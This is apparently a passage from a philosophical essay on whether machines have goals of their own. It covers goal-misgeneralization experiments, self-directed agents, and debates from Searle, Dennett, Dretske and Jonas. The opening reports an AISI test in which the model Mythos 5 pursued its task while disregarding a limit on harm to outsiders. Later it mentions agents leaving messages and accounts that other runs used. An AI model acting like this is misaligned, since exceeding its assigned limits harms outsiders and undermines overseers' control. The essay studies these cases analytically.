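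AISI wanted the data found without harm to outsiders, but in the attack Mythos 5 steered towards finding the data. If the limit on harm was part of the assigned task, the model was pursuing a reduced version of that task, and so a different goal from the one AISI set. Järviniemi and colleagues think the cause may be training that favours finishing the job. Simpler programs show how training can leave a system with a goal its developers did not intend.

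### Goals that training leaves behind

In *goal misgeneralization*, a trained system keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues a different outcome from the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a program on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left and dodges monsters to reach a coin, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. The coin was at the far right in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program generally ran past it to the end of the level.

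The researchers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score on every training level. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the program on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The program got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline that moves right blindly and jumps at random. The 3.63-point difference may well come from the program's skill at not dying on the way. In one recording, the coin is behind the program as it jumps against the right-hand wall until time runs out.

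Armstrong and colleagues then used their company's algorithm to compare images from the new levels with images from training. It produced two candidate goals, which matched going right and getting the coin. After a person picked the coin and the agent was trained further on that choice, success rose to 71.70%. A single human choice therefore supplied the information missing from the reward, but someone first had to notice that the reward fit more than one goal.

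Designers who anticipate the problem can also prevent it easily. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether a program that behaves this way has a goal or has just broken down. The test compares how probable the system's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable the path would be if a fixed rule linked each observation to an action. If the first probability is higher, the system counts as goal-directed. When they applied the test in a small grid world, the probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the place where the target used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random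 until they hit a memorised route. A worn sensor on the hospital robot would behave like a fixed rule, so the porters need a test of this kind, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complicated surroundings.

The CoinRun program's goal is harder to identify. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the program went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall. But part of the network estimated how good each situation was, and those estimates were highest when the character stood just in front of the wall. Saying that the program's goal was to go right therefore means judging the goal by the program's movements rather than by these estimates.

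Running right could also be a habit rather than the pursuit of an outcome. A maze game called Keys and Chests gives a better case and is the closest experimental match for the robot at the dock. The program needed a key to open each chest and earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth fetching. The researchers then gave it mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The program went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

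Collecting keys had been a means of doing the task, but the program continued after it had all the keys it could use. Judged by its content, collecting keys was a new goal, since nobody had assigned it and the surplus keys did nothing for the task. However, the game shows the keys a player already holds in a corner of the screen, and the program occasionally spent the rest of a round trying to reach those pictures. A program that aimed to possess keys would have had no reason to chase the ones it had, so it may have been steering towards anything that looked like a key.

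*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) confirms that programs can fail at the intended goal while doing well at a substitute that nobody rewarded. Its remedy is to choose training levels by "regret", the gap between a program's score and the best possible score. The gap is large on levels where pursuing the substitute leads to a low score, so the program practises on those levels more.

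In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether such leftover goals form any consistent pattern. They trained 108 programs to reach objects of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes that each held only one object. They then offered the programs 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the programs had never seen. Training had never required a choice between objects, so the programs could have picked erratically.

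To test for consistency, the researchers gave each object a score for each program. The predicted chance that the program picks object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If A scores one point more than B, the program should pick A about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. No such scores can fit a program that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young worked out the scores from some of the pairs and used them to predict the favourite in the others, correctly in 89.73% of cases. It is easier to credit these programs with something like preferences than to credit the CoinRun program with a goal, because one set of scores predicts so many new choices.

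No one can tell from the reward what those preferences will be. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour. But colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where a program trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Targets that the system picks for itself

Some designers want a machine to choose its own activities. One simple method is a curiosity reward. The program predicts what it will observe after each action, and the larger its error, the larger its reward. It therefore seeks out situations it can't yet predict and moves on once it can. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained a program on *Super Mario Bros.* with this kind of reward and no points from the game. It learned to get through more than 30% of the first level, because dying early sent it back to scenery it could already predict.

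A designer may reward a program for curiosity only to help it do its assigned task. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 finding by Satinder Singh and others that a system with limited experience often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a substitute reward. But the program can end up pursuing the substitute at the expense of the task. For example, a program rewarded for prediction errors may stay and watch a television showing random noise, because the noise never becomes predictable. Even then, the program is pursuing a reward that the designer wrote.

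"Autotelic" agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", generate their own targets, choose among them and practise reaching them.

| Step | What the system does | What the designer fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Comes up with a situation to bring about, such as standing inside the lift | The sensors, and the terms in which the system can describe a situation |
| Choose | Picks a target on which it is improving quickly | The rule that improvement makes a target attractive |
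| Practise | Finds actions that reach the target | The body and the learning method |
| Judge | Compares the result with the target | In simple systems, what counts as success |

Suppose the hospital robot worked this way. Between its last two batches of attempts, its success rate rose from 96% to 97% at reaching the linen store and from 30% to 45% at getting into a crowded lift, but stayed at 2% at opening a jammed door. It would mostly practise getting into the lift, because it had improved most there. Once it could do that nearly every time, it would stop improving and move on.

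Designers can also let a program make up some of its own goals. In IMAGINE, a 2020 system by Cédric Colas and colleagues, a simulated partner described in words what the program had just done. The program recombined the words into descriptions of things it had never done, such as growing a plant after it had learned to grow an animal, and then tried to make them true. It also learned how to recognise success from the partner's descriptions. The designers still supplied the method of recombining words and the drive to pursue the results.

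While the robot is practising the lift, boarding it is arguably a new goal, because nobody chose that target. The developers may have included the practice as a means of improving deliveries, but the robot need not connect lifts with medicines. However, the robot drops the goal as soon as the designer's rule favours something else, and it can't revise that rule. If a robot of this kind guarded its dock, it would probably stop once guarding became easy.

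### Change after the machine starts work

A hospital might retrain its delivery robot to collect laundry. Brown and Young's experiment offers evidence about the effects of such retraining, because 96 of their 108 programs went through a second round of training with a new target object. Preferences from the first round survived the second, even for features that the new target lacked. Earlier preferences could also weaken new ones. A program trained on a red cross and then a red ring would learn to value rings less than one trained on a black cross and then a red ring, because redness already led it to the target. Reversing the order of the two rounds could change the final preferences substantially.

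The laundry robot might therefore keep seeking out the pharmacy. That goal would be new relative to its present task and would not help it collect laundry. But it would still come from people, who once wanted the robot to deliver medicines. The programs tested were small and ran in eight-by-eight mazes, so they show that the effect is possible, but not how strong it would be in a working robot.

Memory can change a machine's behaviour without any retraining. AI agents on long jobs often replace the record of their earlier work with a summary that leaves things out. Suppose the robot keeps written notes, and one reads "Keep the dock clear so that the battery is full for the eight o'clock round." After the note has been shortened several times, only "Keep the dock clear" remains. The robot now treats this as an instruction rather than a means to a full battery. It keeps guarding the dock even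 when there is no longer an eight o'clock round.

If the robot is still trying to do what its notes require, the guarding would be a mistake about the task more than a new goal, and correcting the note should stop it. The AISI replays suggest that the kind of correction matters, since facts about the maintainer never stopped Mythos 5 but an explicit instruction usually did. The robot might likewise ignore a note saying the dock is no longer needed but obey one telling it to leave the dock alone.

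Other people and machines can also influence a system after it starts work. During AISI's July test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Agents in later runs found and used these. They already had the same task, so the messages gave them new means of doing it but did not change their goal. It is harder to tell when someone has talked a machine into a different goal, because many machines take instructions by design. If a visitor tells the hospital robot to guard the dock and it obeys, it is following an order from the wrong person. Guarding would begin to look like the robot's own goal if it continued after the visitor had withdrawn the request.

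### Testing the robot at the dock

To find out whether the robot now guards the dock as an end in itself, the hospital could first make charging unnecessary. Engineers would fit a power supply that never runs down and let the robot learn that it no longer needs to charge. Its other behaviour should show whether it has learned this. For example, it might stop planning charging stops and start taking long routes that it used to avoid. If it does and still guards the dock, it isn't guarding for the sake of power.

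A habit could survive that test, so the engineers might next put a barrier where the robot usually parks, leaving it an unfamiliar way to keep the cleaning machines off, such as closing the corridor door. A robot acting from habit would keep driving at the barrier, while one that closed the door would be pursuing an outcome. A dummy dock with no power would help to show which outcome, because the robot may be guarding anything that looks like a dock, just as the Keys and Chests program chased pictures of keys.

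The engineers should also read and correct any notes the robot keeps, and wait to see whether the guarding fades once no cleaning machine has got past the robot for a month. If the guarding fades, the robot was probably practising.

Finally, they could measure what the robot will give up to guard the dock. They might restart deliveries and make it choose between leaving the dock and letting one medicine arrive late, then two, then five, and mix in choices between deliveries and other things it does. If guarding is an end for the robot, it should give up something for it, and its choices should fit a single ranking, as the choices of Brown and Young's programs mostly did. If it leaves the dock for any delivery, guarding may still be an end, but a very minor one that it pursues when it has nothing else to do.

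## Whether a machine's goals are only borrowed from its maker

Even if the robot at the dock passes all of these tests, some philosophers would say that it has no goal of its own. They think its inner states are about docks and batteries only because people have given them that meaning, just as people give the lines on a map their meaning.

### Original and derived aboutness

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*, from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) notes that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg isn't about anything. A mental state can also be about something that doesn't exist, as when a person wants a two-ton diamond. Similarly, a robot can have the goal of a full battery and never get one.

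A printed sentence about Napoleon is about him because people who know of Napoleon use sentences like it to talk about him. Its intentionality is *derived*. If a state is about something without depending on anyone else's purposes in this way, its intentionality is *original*, and the usual examples are people's thoughts. The argument that machines have only borrowed goals then runs as follows:

1. A machine's inner states are about things only because of the purposes of the people who made it or use it.
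2. Nothing is a goal unless it is about the outcome it aims at.
3. So whatever counts as a machine's goal does so only because of those people's purposes.
4. Surprising behaviour doesn't change this. A misprint can give a sentence a meaning that its author never intended, but the new meaning still comes from the people who speak the language.
5. So a machine has no underived goals, however much it surprises its makers.

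The second step is open to doubt, since a bacterium steers towards sugar, perhaps without representing anything. Most of the debate is about the first step, which people often support with a series of examples. An encyclopedia is only a tool, so an encyclopedia that answers typed questions is only a tool, and so is a chess computer that hides its plans from its opponent. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme rather than an argument. That seems fair, because what is true of the encyclopedia might stop being true somewhere along the series.

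In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him Chinese questions, and he uses the rules to match the shapes of the characters and pass back other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word, even though he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle thought it wouldn't help to put the room inside a robot, with some of the characters coming from a camera and others driving the motors. Inside the hospital robot, the man would keep the cleaning machines off the dock without knowing that there was a dock.

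Searle allowed that a man-made object could have original intentionality if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that a program could supply those powers. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, a page of course notes from Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, he later went further and argued that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol, because observers have to treat it as one.

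Searle's critics replied that the man in the Chinese room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His answer is less convincing about goals than about understanding. A clerk who worked through a chess program by hand, knowing only the marks and the rules for changing them, would have no wish to capture a queen. Yet the resulting moves would keep closing in on the queen, and would adjust when it escaped. We therefore can't tell from the clerk's wishes whether anything in the system has the goal of capturing it.

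Fred Dretske, whose account of learning appeared earlier, also began by siding with Searle. In *Machines and the mental* (1985) he held that a computer has no access to what its symbols mean. A computer adding up a hospital's drug bill would handle its symbols the same way if they stood for votes, so their meaning doesn't help explain what the machine does. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986) he added that symbols count as information only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them. Unlike Searle's appeal to the powers of brains, this gives engineers something to try. They would need to build a machine in which what a state is about helps explain what the state does.

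### Sub-goals and the people behind them

Popa takes a more moderate view in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Popa accepts that a learning system can have minimal agency and set sub-goals that its designers never listed, but argues that the higher goals those sub-goals serve still belong to the people who research, design and approve the system.

Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. The designers' aim of getting people to seek help explains why erring in that direction makes sense, while the software's inner workings don't. But we can explain why animals survive and reproduce without mentioning a designer. Popa thinks that even if artificial organisms reproduced, they would do so for a research project, perhaps because breeding them cost less than building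 each generation from scratch.

Popa is concerned with responsibility. Suppose a toy robot learns that racing around the flat entertains a child, and then knocks the child over. Some writers have concluded that nobody is responsible, because nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn. Popa replies that the designers set the goal of entertaining children and should also have protected the child's safety.

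This is a sensible way to decide who should answer for the accident, but it doesn't show that every goal a machine pursues belongs to its designers. The designers of the program in Keys and Chests were responsible for it, but none of them wanted it to collect keys it couldn't use. Describing the program as merely failing at their goal leaves out how organised the failure was.

### Sampling and choosing

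In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models, whose output depends partly on chance, are not morally responsible for anything. The argument rests on the difference between original intentionality, which Keshet calls "intrinsic", and derived intentionality. A person's belief that there is a dog in the yard has the first kind, and the person is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer reading has only the second kind. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is malfunctioning but not mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, that such an agent needs both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own, and that language models have neither.

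A model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(score / T) / the sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, and a lower T makes the highest-scoring token more likely. With only two tokens and T = 1, this is the formula Brown and Young used for their maze programs' choices. Suppose a language model controls the hospital robot and has to write either "wait", which scores 2, or "go", which scores 1. The computer draws the token at random with these probabilities, so the robot would go in about 27 of every 100 identical situations at T = 1, and in about 12 at T = 0.5.

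Keshet is right that a random draw like this isn't a choice. It doesn't involve weighing waiting against going, so varying answers are no reason to call a model free. But engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token, and the robot would then wait every time. Someone who tosses a coin to pick between two restaurants has still chosen to eat out. Similarly, if the model has goals, they affect the scores even when a random draw picks the token.

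Keshet extends the argument to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, on the grounds that the reasoning is also a string of tokens produced from learned statistical patterns. That description is accurate as far as it goes, but one could also describe a person's deliberation as nerve cells firing along connections that experience has strengthened, and reasons wouldn't appear in that description either. Since Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, describing the mechanism isn't enough to rule it out.

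Keshet's account of training is also out of date. It describes models as learning to predict the next token of human text, with sampling used only after training has finished. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, in which models also learn from their own sampled attempts. These models have therefore learned from results as well as from imitation, though this doesn't give them commitments.

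Better evidence for Keshet is that a model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. If models generally behave like this, they are poor candidates for moral responsibility, and probably for endorsed goals too. They might still have simpler goals, just as a dog can want to get out of the garden even though it can't make a promise.

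### Computers and the word "I"

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued on different grounds that a computer can never have a will of its own. She held that an agent must be able to form intentions, which requires a first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself as "I". Machines lack this perspective, she argued, so they aren't agents.

To show that "I" is more than another name for oneself, Baker tells a story about a New York multimillionaire called J. Johnson. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont, where he wakes without his memory and finds work on a sheep farm. When he reads about the missing J. Johnson, he believes that J. Johnson is rich, but not that he himself is. Later he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that J. Johnson's businesses have collapsed, so he believes that he himself is rich and that J. Johnson isn't. Since he can hold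 either belief without the other, "I am rich" and "J. Johnson is rich" must be different beliefs, even though both are about the same man.

Baker took her account of intention from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do something is to think "I shall do it" in a way that endorses doing it. An intention therefore requires thinking of oneself as "I", so Johnson can't intend to go home merely by connecting J. Johnson with going home.

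Baker gives two main reasons why a computer couldn't think of itself as "I". First, programs follow rules, and no rule leads from facts about a person to that person's thoughts about themselves as "I". Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. Second, a computer that prints "I" uses it as a name, and someone who uses a name can be mistaken about whom it refers to. A computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and another computer, R, might get every question about "Q" right and yet answer every question about "you" as if it were R. By contrast, a woman who says "I have heartburn" may be having a heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose chest hurts.

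The first reason proves less than Baker needs. If no rule leads to the first-person perspective, then people didn't acquire it by following a rule either. Babies don't work out from the evidence that they are themselves. A machine might likewise acquire the perspective through how it is built or develops, without deducing it.

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, reads Baker as denying machines *original* agency. A robot may act, but only as an extension of its designer. He makes two replies. One is that forming an intention doesn't require thinking "I". On Donald Davidson's account, a person does one thing with the intention of doing another if three conditions hold:

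- They are in favour of doing the second thing.
- They believe that by doing the first they will do the second.
- These attitudes cause the action in the right way.

The last condition deals with flukes. A man who wants to go to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. A hijacker then diverts it to England. The man's wishes and beliefs led him to board, and he got where he wanted to go, but only by luck.

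Baker could answer that the belief in the second condition already contains an "I", because the man has to believe that *he* will reach London. Berkich replies that the belief has to be about the man, but that he can have it without thinking of himself as "I". Berkich imagines a caveman called Thog who sees a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before he moved, the tiger would probably eat him. The example is a little unfair to Baker, who said that people can intend things without putting them into words. But it supports the view that acting on an intention takes less self-awareness than she required.

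Berkich also replies that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares programming as Baker conceives it to a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into the edge of a plastic disk. Whoever cuts the notches decides where the car goes. But suppose the car had an echo sounder and recut its own disk when it met an obstacle, or kept the disks that worked and copied them with small changes. Nobody would have written its route. Similarly, mission control told the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* where to go, and the rovers mapped the ground and picked routes around the obstacles.

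Berkich calls this the crudest sort of intention, and admits that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. Searle would say that it can't, and that a rover's map is about rocks only because engineers read it that way. If Berkich is right, a machine doesn't need to think "I" to form an intention, but the intention might still be borrowed from its maker.

Baker later softened her position. In her 1981 paper she had already allowed that chimpanzees trained to recognise themselves might have a rudimentary self-consciousness, though she denied that they were agents in the full sense. She later distinguished two first-person perspectives. The *robust* one is the ability to think of oneself as oneself without using a name or description. In *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, Baker says this ability makes all self-knowledge possible. The *rudimentary* one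 requires no concept of oneself. A dog digging up a bone it has buried reasons, roughly, "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." "Over there" means a direction from where the dog is, so the dog is at the centre of its reasoning without having to think about itself. Baker connects the rudimentary perspective with minimal agency and attributes it to infants and adult animals.

Baker didn't say that robots have the rudimentary first-person perspective, but Berkich suggests extending the idea to them. The hospital robot seems a fair candidate. It steers by its distance from the dock, and its program can turn its wheels without having to identify which robot they belong to. Reflecting on whether to keep guarding the dock would probably require the robust perspective. Berkich complains that Baker never explains how children get from the rudimentary perspective to the robust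 one, and without such an explanation it is hard to say what would stop a machine from doing the same.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

Daniel Dennett's best-known objection to the argument from borrowed goals starts from an imaginary robot. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for more than four hundred years. The sleeper's children will be long dead by then, and later descendants may not care.

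The sleeper could put the capsule in a fixed building with plenty of water and sunlight, but the building couldn't move if someone planned a motorway through the site. So the sleeper builds a giant robot with the capsule inside. The robot has to find energy, and spot danger and avoid it. Since the sleeper can't wake up to give orders, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may also need to compete with other robots for fuel, or judge when an alliance with them is worth the risk.

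A robot like this will set itself goals, some of which may take a century to achieve. Some will be bad ideas, and another robot might even persuade it to put a different mission ahead of the sleeper's safety. The first robot will also monitor its own states closely enough to report how it interprets them, and Dennett thinks these reports would be some of the best evidence available about its plans.

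The argument from borrowed goals holds that the robot doesn't really plan or decide anything, because it exists only to protect the sleeper. Dennett answers that people are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins called living bodies "survival machines" for genes. Genes can't look ahead or move out of danger, but over millions of years natural selection has built bodies that do these things in ways that tend to preserve the genes. This process produced human intelligence, which people also use for purposes that do nothing for their genes, as when they join a monastery. The robot that gives up on the sleeper similarly departs from the purpose it was built for.

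If being designed to serve something else makes a goal merely derived, then human goals are merely derived too. But if human goals are real despite their origin, then a robot's origin doesn't show that its goals aren't real.

Dennett accepts that human intentionality is derived, and thinks no one has ever had any other kind. He concludes that people have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, just as the coin device moved to Panama had no authority about what its states meant. He also concludes that when two interpretations of a thought fit equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

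Many philosophers ignored the argument. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was "dumfounded" by this, because he thought the biology behind it wasn't even controversial. He was right that selection shaped human brains, but it doesn't follow that human thoughts get their meaning from selection, and his opponents reject that step.

### Natural selection has no intentions to lend

The robot can borrow the sleeper's intentions, but natural selection doesn't intend anything. If intentions can only be borrowed from something that has them, it is hard to see how people could have borrowed theirs from natural selection. Dennett raises this difficulty himself and answers that selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another without anyone having the reason in mind. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm.

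That is a good explanation of how hearts can have functions, but it doesn't make human thoughts derived in the way a map's meaning is. A map's meaning depends on people whose thoughts already have meaning. If human thoughts came from a process with no thoughts in it, they don't depend on anyone's intentions, so they count as original. Dennett's comparison therefore doesn't show that human thoughts are derived in the way the coin device's states are.

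It does weaken his opponents' case in another way, though. If original intentionality could come from a process that had none, no earlier mind has to supply it. Something similar could happen in a machine. The machine would have a designer, but the question is whether its states got their present roles from the designer's intentions or from something else that happened to it.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, raises two other objections to Dennett's comparison. One is that selection may not explain why an individual has its traits. Suppose an animal is born with a useful mutation, its sibling lacks the mutation and dies, and the survivor passes the trait on to its young. The philosopher Elliott Sober would say that the young have the trait because of mutation and inheritance, not because the sibling died. Others reply that selection repeated over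 many generations can help explain such traits, and the dispute continues.

The other objection contrasts designed things with evolved ones. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it, or others of its type, to open them. A person's heart is supposedly for pumping because selection favoured earlier hearts that pumped, but that explanation works only if we can first say what makes it the same type of thing as those hearts. Shape can't be the answer, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent can't be either, because an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian share a line of descent, but a wing isn't a foreleg. Defining hearts by their function of pumping would be circular. Nanay concludes that a designer's plan is enough to explain what a computer is for, but natural selection isn't enough to explain what a mind is for.

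Nanay adds that none of this shows that computers can't think. It also doesn't show that all their goals are borrowed. A designer's plan may explain what a corkscrew is for, but it doesn't fully explain what a trained program steers towards. The CoinRun program was meant to get the coin, but it ran to the right. To explain why, one has to look at its training.

### What a machine learns for itself

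Dretske accepted part of Dennett's conclusion about the survival robot. He thought people could make an artifact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. On its first day, the robot's states would mean only what its engineers had assigned to them, however well the engineers had foreseen its surroundings. After some days or years in service, it would have learned to respond to things because of what its states indicated, and those states would then have a meaning that nobody had assigned.

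This view is more generous and more plausible than Dretske's 1993 remark that nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. It also undercuts the first step of the argument from borrowed goals, since it allows a machine's states to get their meaning from the machine's own history. If Dretske is right, a goal the hospital robot learned on the wards could be underived, but a target an engineer typed in on its first morning could not.

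The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the period in which it can be wrong. Fodor asked whether a whistle blows when the first period ends. Any such line looks arbitrary for an animal that learns all its life, but many AI systems do have one, because engineers stop the training and freeze the network on a known date.

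But knowing the date doesn't settle what the network learned. In CoinRun's training levels, any state that correlated with the coin also correlated with the right-hand end. Biologists face the same problem with frogs. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it, and it may have mistaken the pellet for a fly or correctly detected a small, dark, moving thing. Dretske wanted learning to give each state one definite meaning, and in cases like these it doesn't. But a goal can be vague without being borrowed. The developers hadn't asked the program to seek either the right-hand side of the level or the wall at the end of it, whichever it was pursuing.

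Dretske's view is also hard to accept when applied to animals. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske said that there are no innate beliefs or concepts, so he would have to deny that the chick does this because of anything it believes or wants. Dennett thinks the behaviour has a purpose even though the chick may not understand it, and that creatures can understand the purpose of what they do to different degrees. Dennett's view seems more reasonable than making everything depend on learning. It would also allow a machine to start with goals its designers had built in and gradually make more of them its own.

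### Where a goal came from and whose it is

A woman becomes a doctor because her father wants her to. At forty she would carry on if he changed his mind, and if he asked her to stop she would refuse. The goal came from him, but it is hers now. A courier who is taking a parcel across town may be different. If the sender cancels, she turns round, because she only wanted the parcel to arrive as long as the sender did. Neither woman invented her goal, so knowing where it came from doesn't tell us whose it is. (Philosophers do argue that some ways of instilling a goal, such as secret manipulation, can stop it from being fully a person's own.)

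The robot at the dock is more like the doctor in one respect, since it keeps guarding even though the hospital has no use for this. But a goal can outlast its source and still be derived from it, just as a letter keeps its meaning after the writer has died.

A better test is to ask what would change if people changed their minds about what the thing means. If English speakers swapped the words "north" and "south", a traveller following directions in an old letter would walk the wrong way, even though the letter itself hadn't changed. But if everyone in the hospital agreed that parking at the dock counts as steering away from it, the robot would still park there and the cleaning machines still couldn't charge. People can agree on what the robot is for and what the labels in its software mean to its engineers, but their agreement can't determine which outcome the robot steers towards.

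By this test, even the goal that came from a typing error looks less borrowed than it did at first. The engineers' conventions explain how the code for the dock got into the planner's list of places to keep clear. But once the code is connected to the robot's cameras and wheels, the robot will keep other machines away from the dock whatever anyone decides the list is for. The code is therefore much less like a blue line on a map when it is driving the robot than when it is on an engineer's screen.

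A follower of Searle can still consistently insist that steering, however flexible, isn't enough for having a goal. On that view, the robot would lack goals because of the kind of thing it is, even if it had no maker, so the argument is no longer about borrowing.

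## Whether only living things have ends of their own

If the robot at the dock lacks goals because of the kind of thing it is, we need to know what kind of thing can have them. One well-developed answer, which philosophers reached partly by arguing about torpedoes, is that living things can, because they have to keep acting to go on existing and a robot doesn't.

### Machines that correct their errors

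In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that some machines have a purpose in how they work, not only in their owners' minds. The paper helped start cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They didn't think every machine was purposeful. A clock has a function, but its hands aren't heading for any final position, and a gun works the same way whether someone aims it or fires at random. But they called a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that it has a goal as well as a function.

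The difference is negative feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from a target and uses the gap to correct itself. If someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees in a room at 16, the error is 4 degrees. If the heating makes up half of the error every ten minutes, the room warms to 18, then 19, then 19.5. If an open window then cools it to 17, the error is 3 degrees and the next correction is 1.5. The thermostat doesn't have to detect the window. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* makes the same point about a car's cruise control, which holds 65 miles per hour uphill and into a headwind although it senses only speed.

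Corrections can also be too strong. Suppose the system could cool as well as heat, the target was 20 degrees, and each correction was two and a half times the error. The room would go from 16 degrees to 26, then to 11, then to 33.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed something similar in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum controls feedback in deliberate movement. Comparisons like this made their view attractive because one description seemed to fit both machines and animals.

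Their definition of purpose was much looser than their account of feedback. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admitted that this was vague. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised several of their definitions, including that of behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. He pointed out that, under this definition, a still object "behaves" if other things move around it. The hospital's charging dock would be behaving whenever a cleaning machine rolled past.

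That is easy to repair, but Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. Without them, it is unclear why the torpedo's goal should be the ship rather than the explosion or a certain reading in its own sensors. The 1943 paper also has difficulty with goals that don't exist. It requires signals from the goal to guide the behaviour, but a person can search a drawer for matches that aren't there and so can't send signals.

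In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the earlier paper. Their reply included an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or mechanical sensors and controls were steering.

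It makes hardly any difference to the man on the road, who needs to know where the car will go next, but it does matter if we want to know whether anything in the car wants him dead. In a rejoinder, Taylor explained purpose in terms of desires and beliefs, and noted that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. He was right that similar movements don't settle the question. His worry about picking out goals is less serious, since an experimenter can move the ship or the dock and see what the machine follows.

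### The torpedo and its pilot

The philosopher Hans Jonas replied to the cyberneticists in 1953 by distinguishing between serving a purpose and having one. A pilot who steers a torpedo has a purpose, though it may not be the purpose the torpedo serves, since the pilot may care only about obeying orders. If a homing mechanism replaces the pilot and makes the same turns, the torpedo serves its purpose as well as before, but on Jonas's view only the people who launched it have that purpose.

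So far this resembles the argument from borrowed goals, but Jonas also argued that the torpedo lacks needs, even though it has sensors and a motor. A machine continues to exist when it is idle, whereas an animal must keep taking in food and air and renewing its body or it will die. An animal therefore has something at stake in what it does. Jonas held that only beings like this have needs, and that only beings with needs have goals.

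Immanuel Kant had drawn a similar contrast in 1790. The parts of a watch move one another but don't produce one another, and a watch can't replace a lost wheel or make another watch. A tree grows its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. According to Asma's *Teleology Rises from the Grave*, Kant predicted that there would never be a Newton for a blade of grass, because nobody could remove purpose from the study of living things. Kant was more cautious than Jonas, though. He thought people could understand organisms only in terms of purposes, but he didn't claim to know that the purposes were really there.

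*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* instead distinguishes machines from organisms by where their targets come from. A driver sets the cruise control by pressing a button, but nobody can set the driver that way. The driver may ignore a speed limit, or slow down just to annoy a passenger. People and cruise controls do differ in this way, but trained machines aren't quite like cruise controls. The CoinRun program had no setting that the researchers could switch from "right" to "coin", so they had to train it further to change what it went after. Jonas's contrast is more promising because it doesn't depend on how easily someone can adjust the target.

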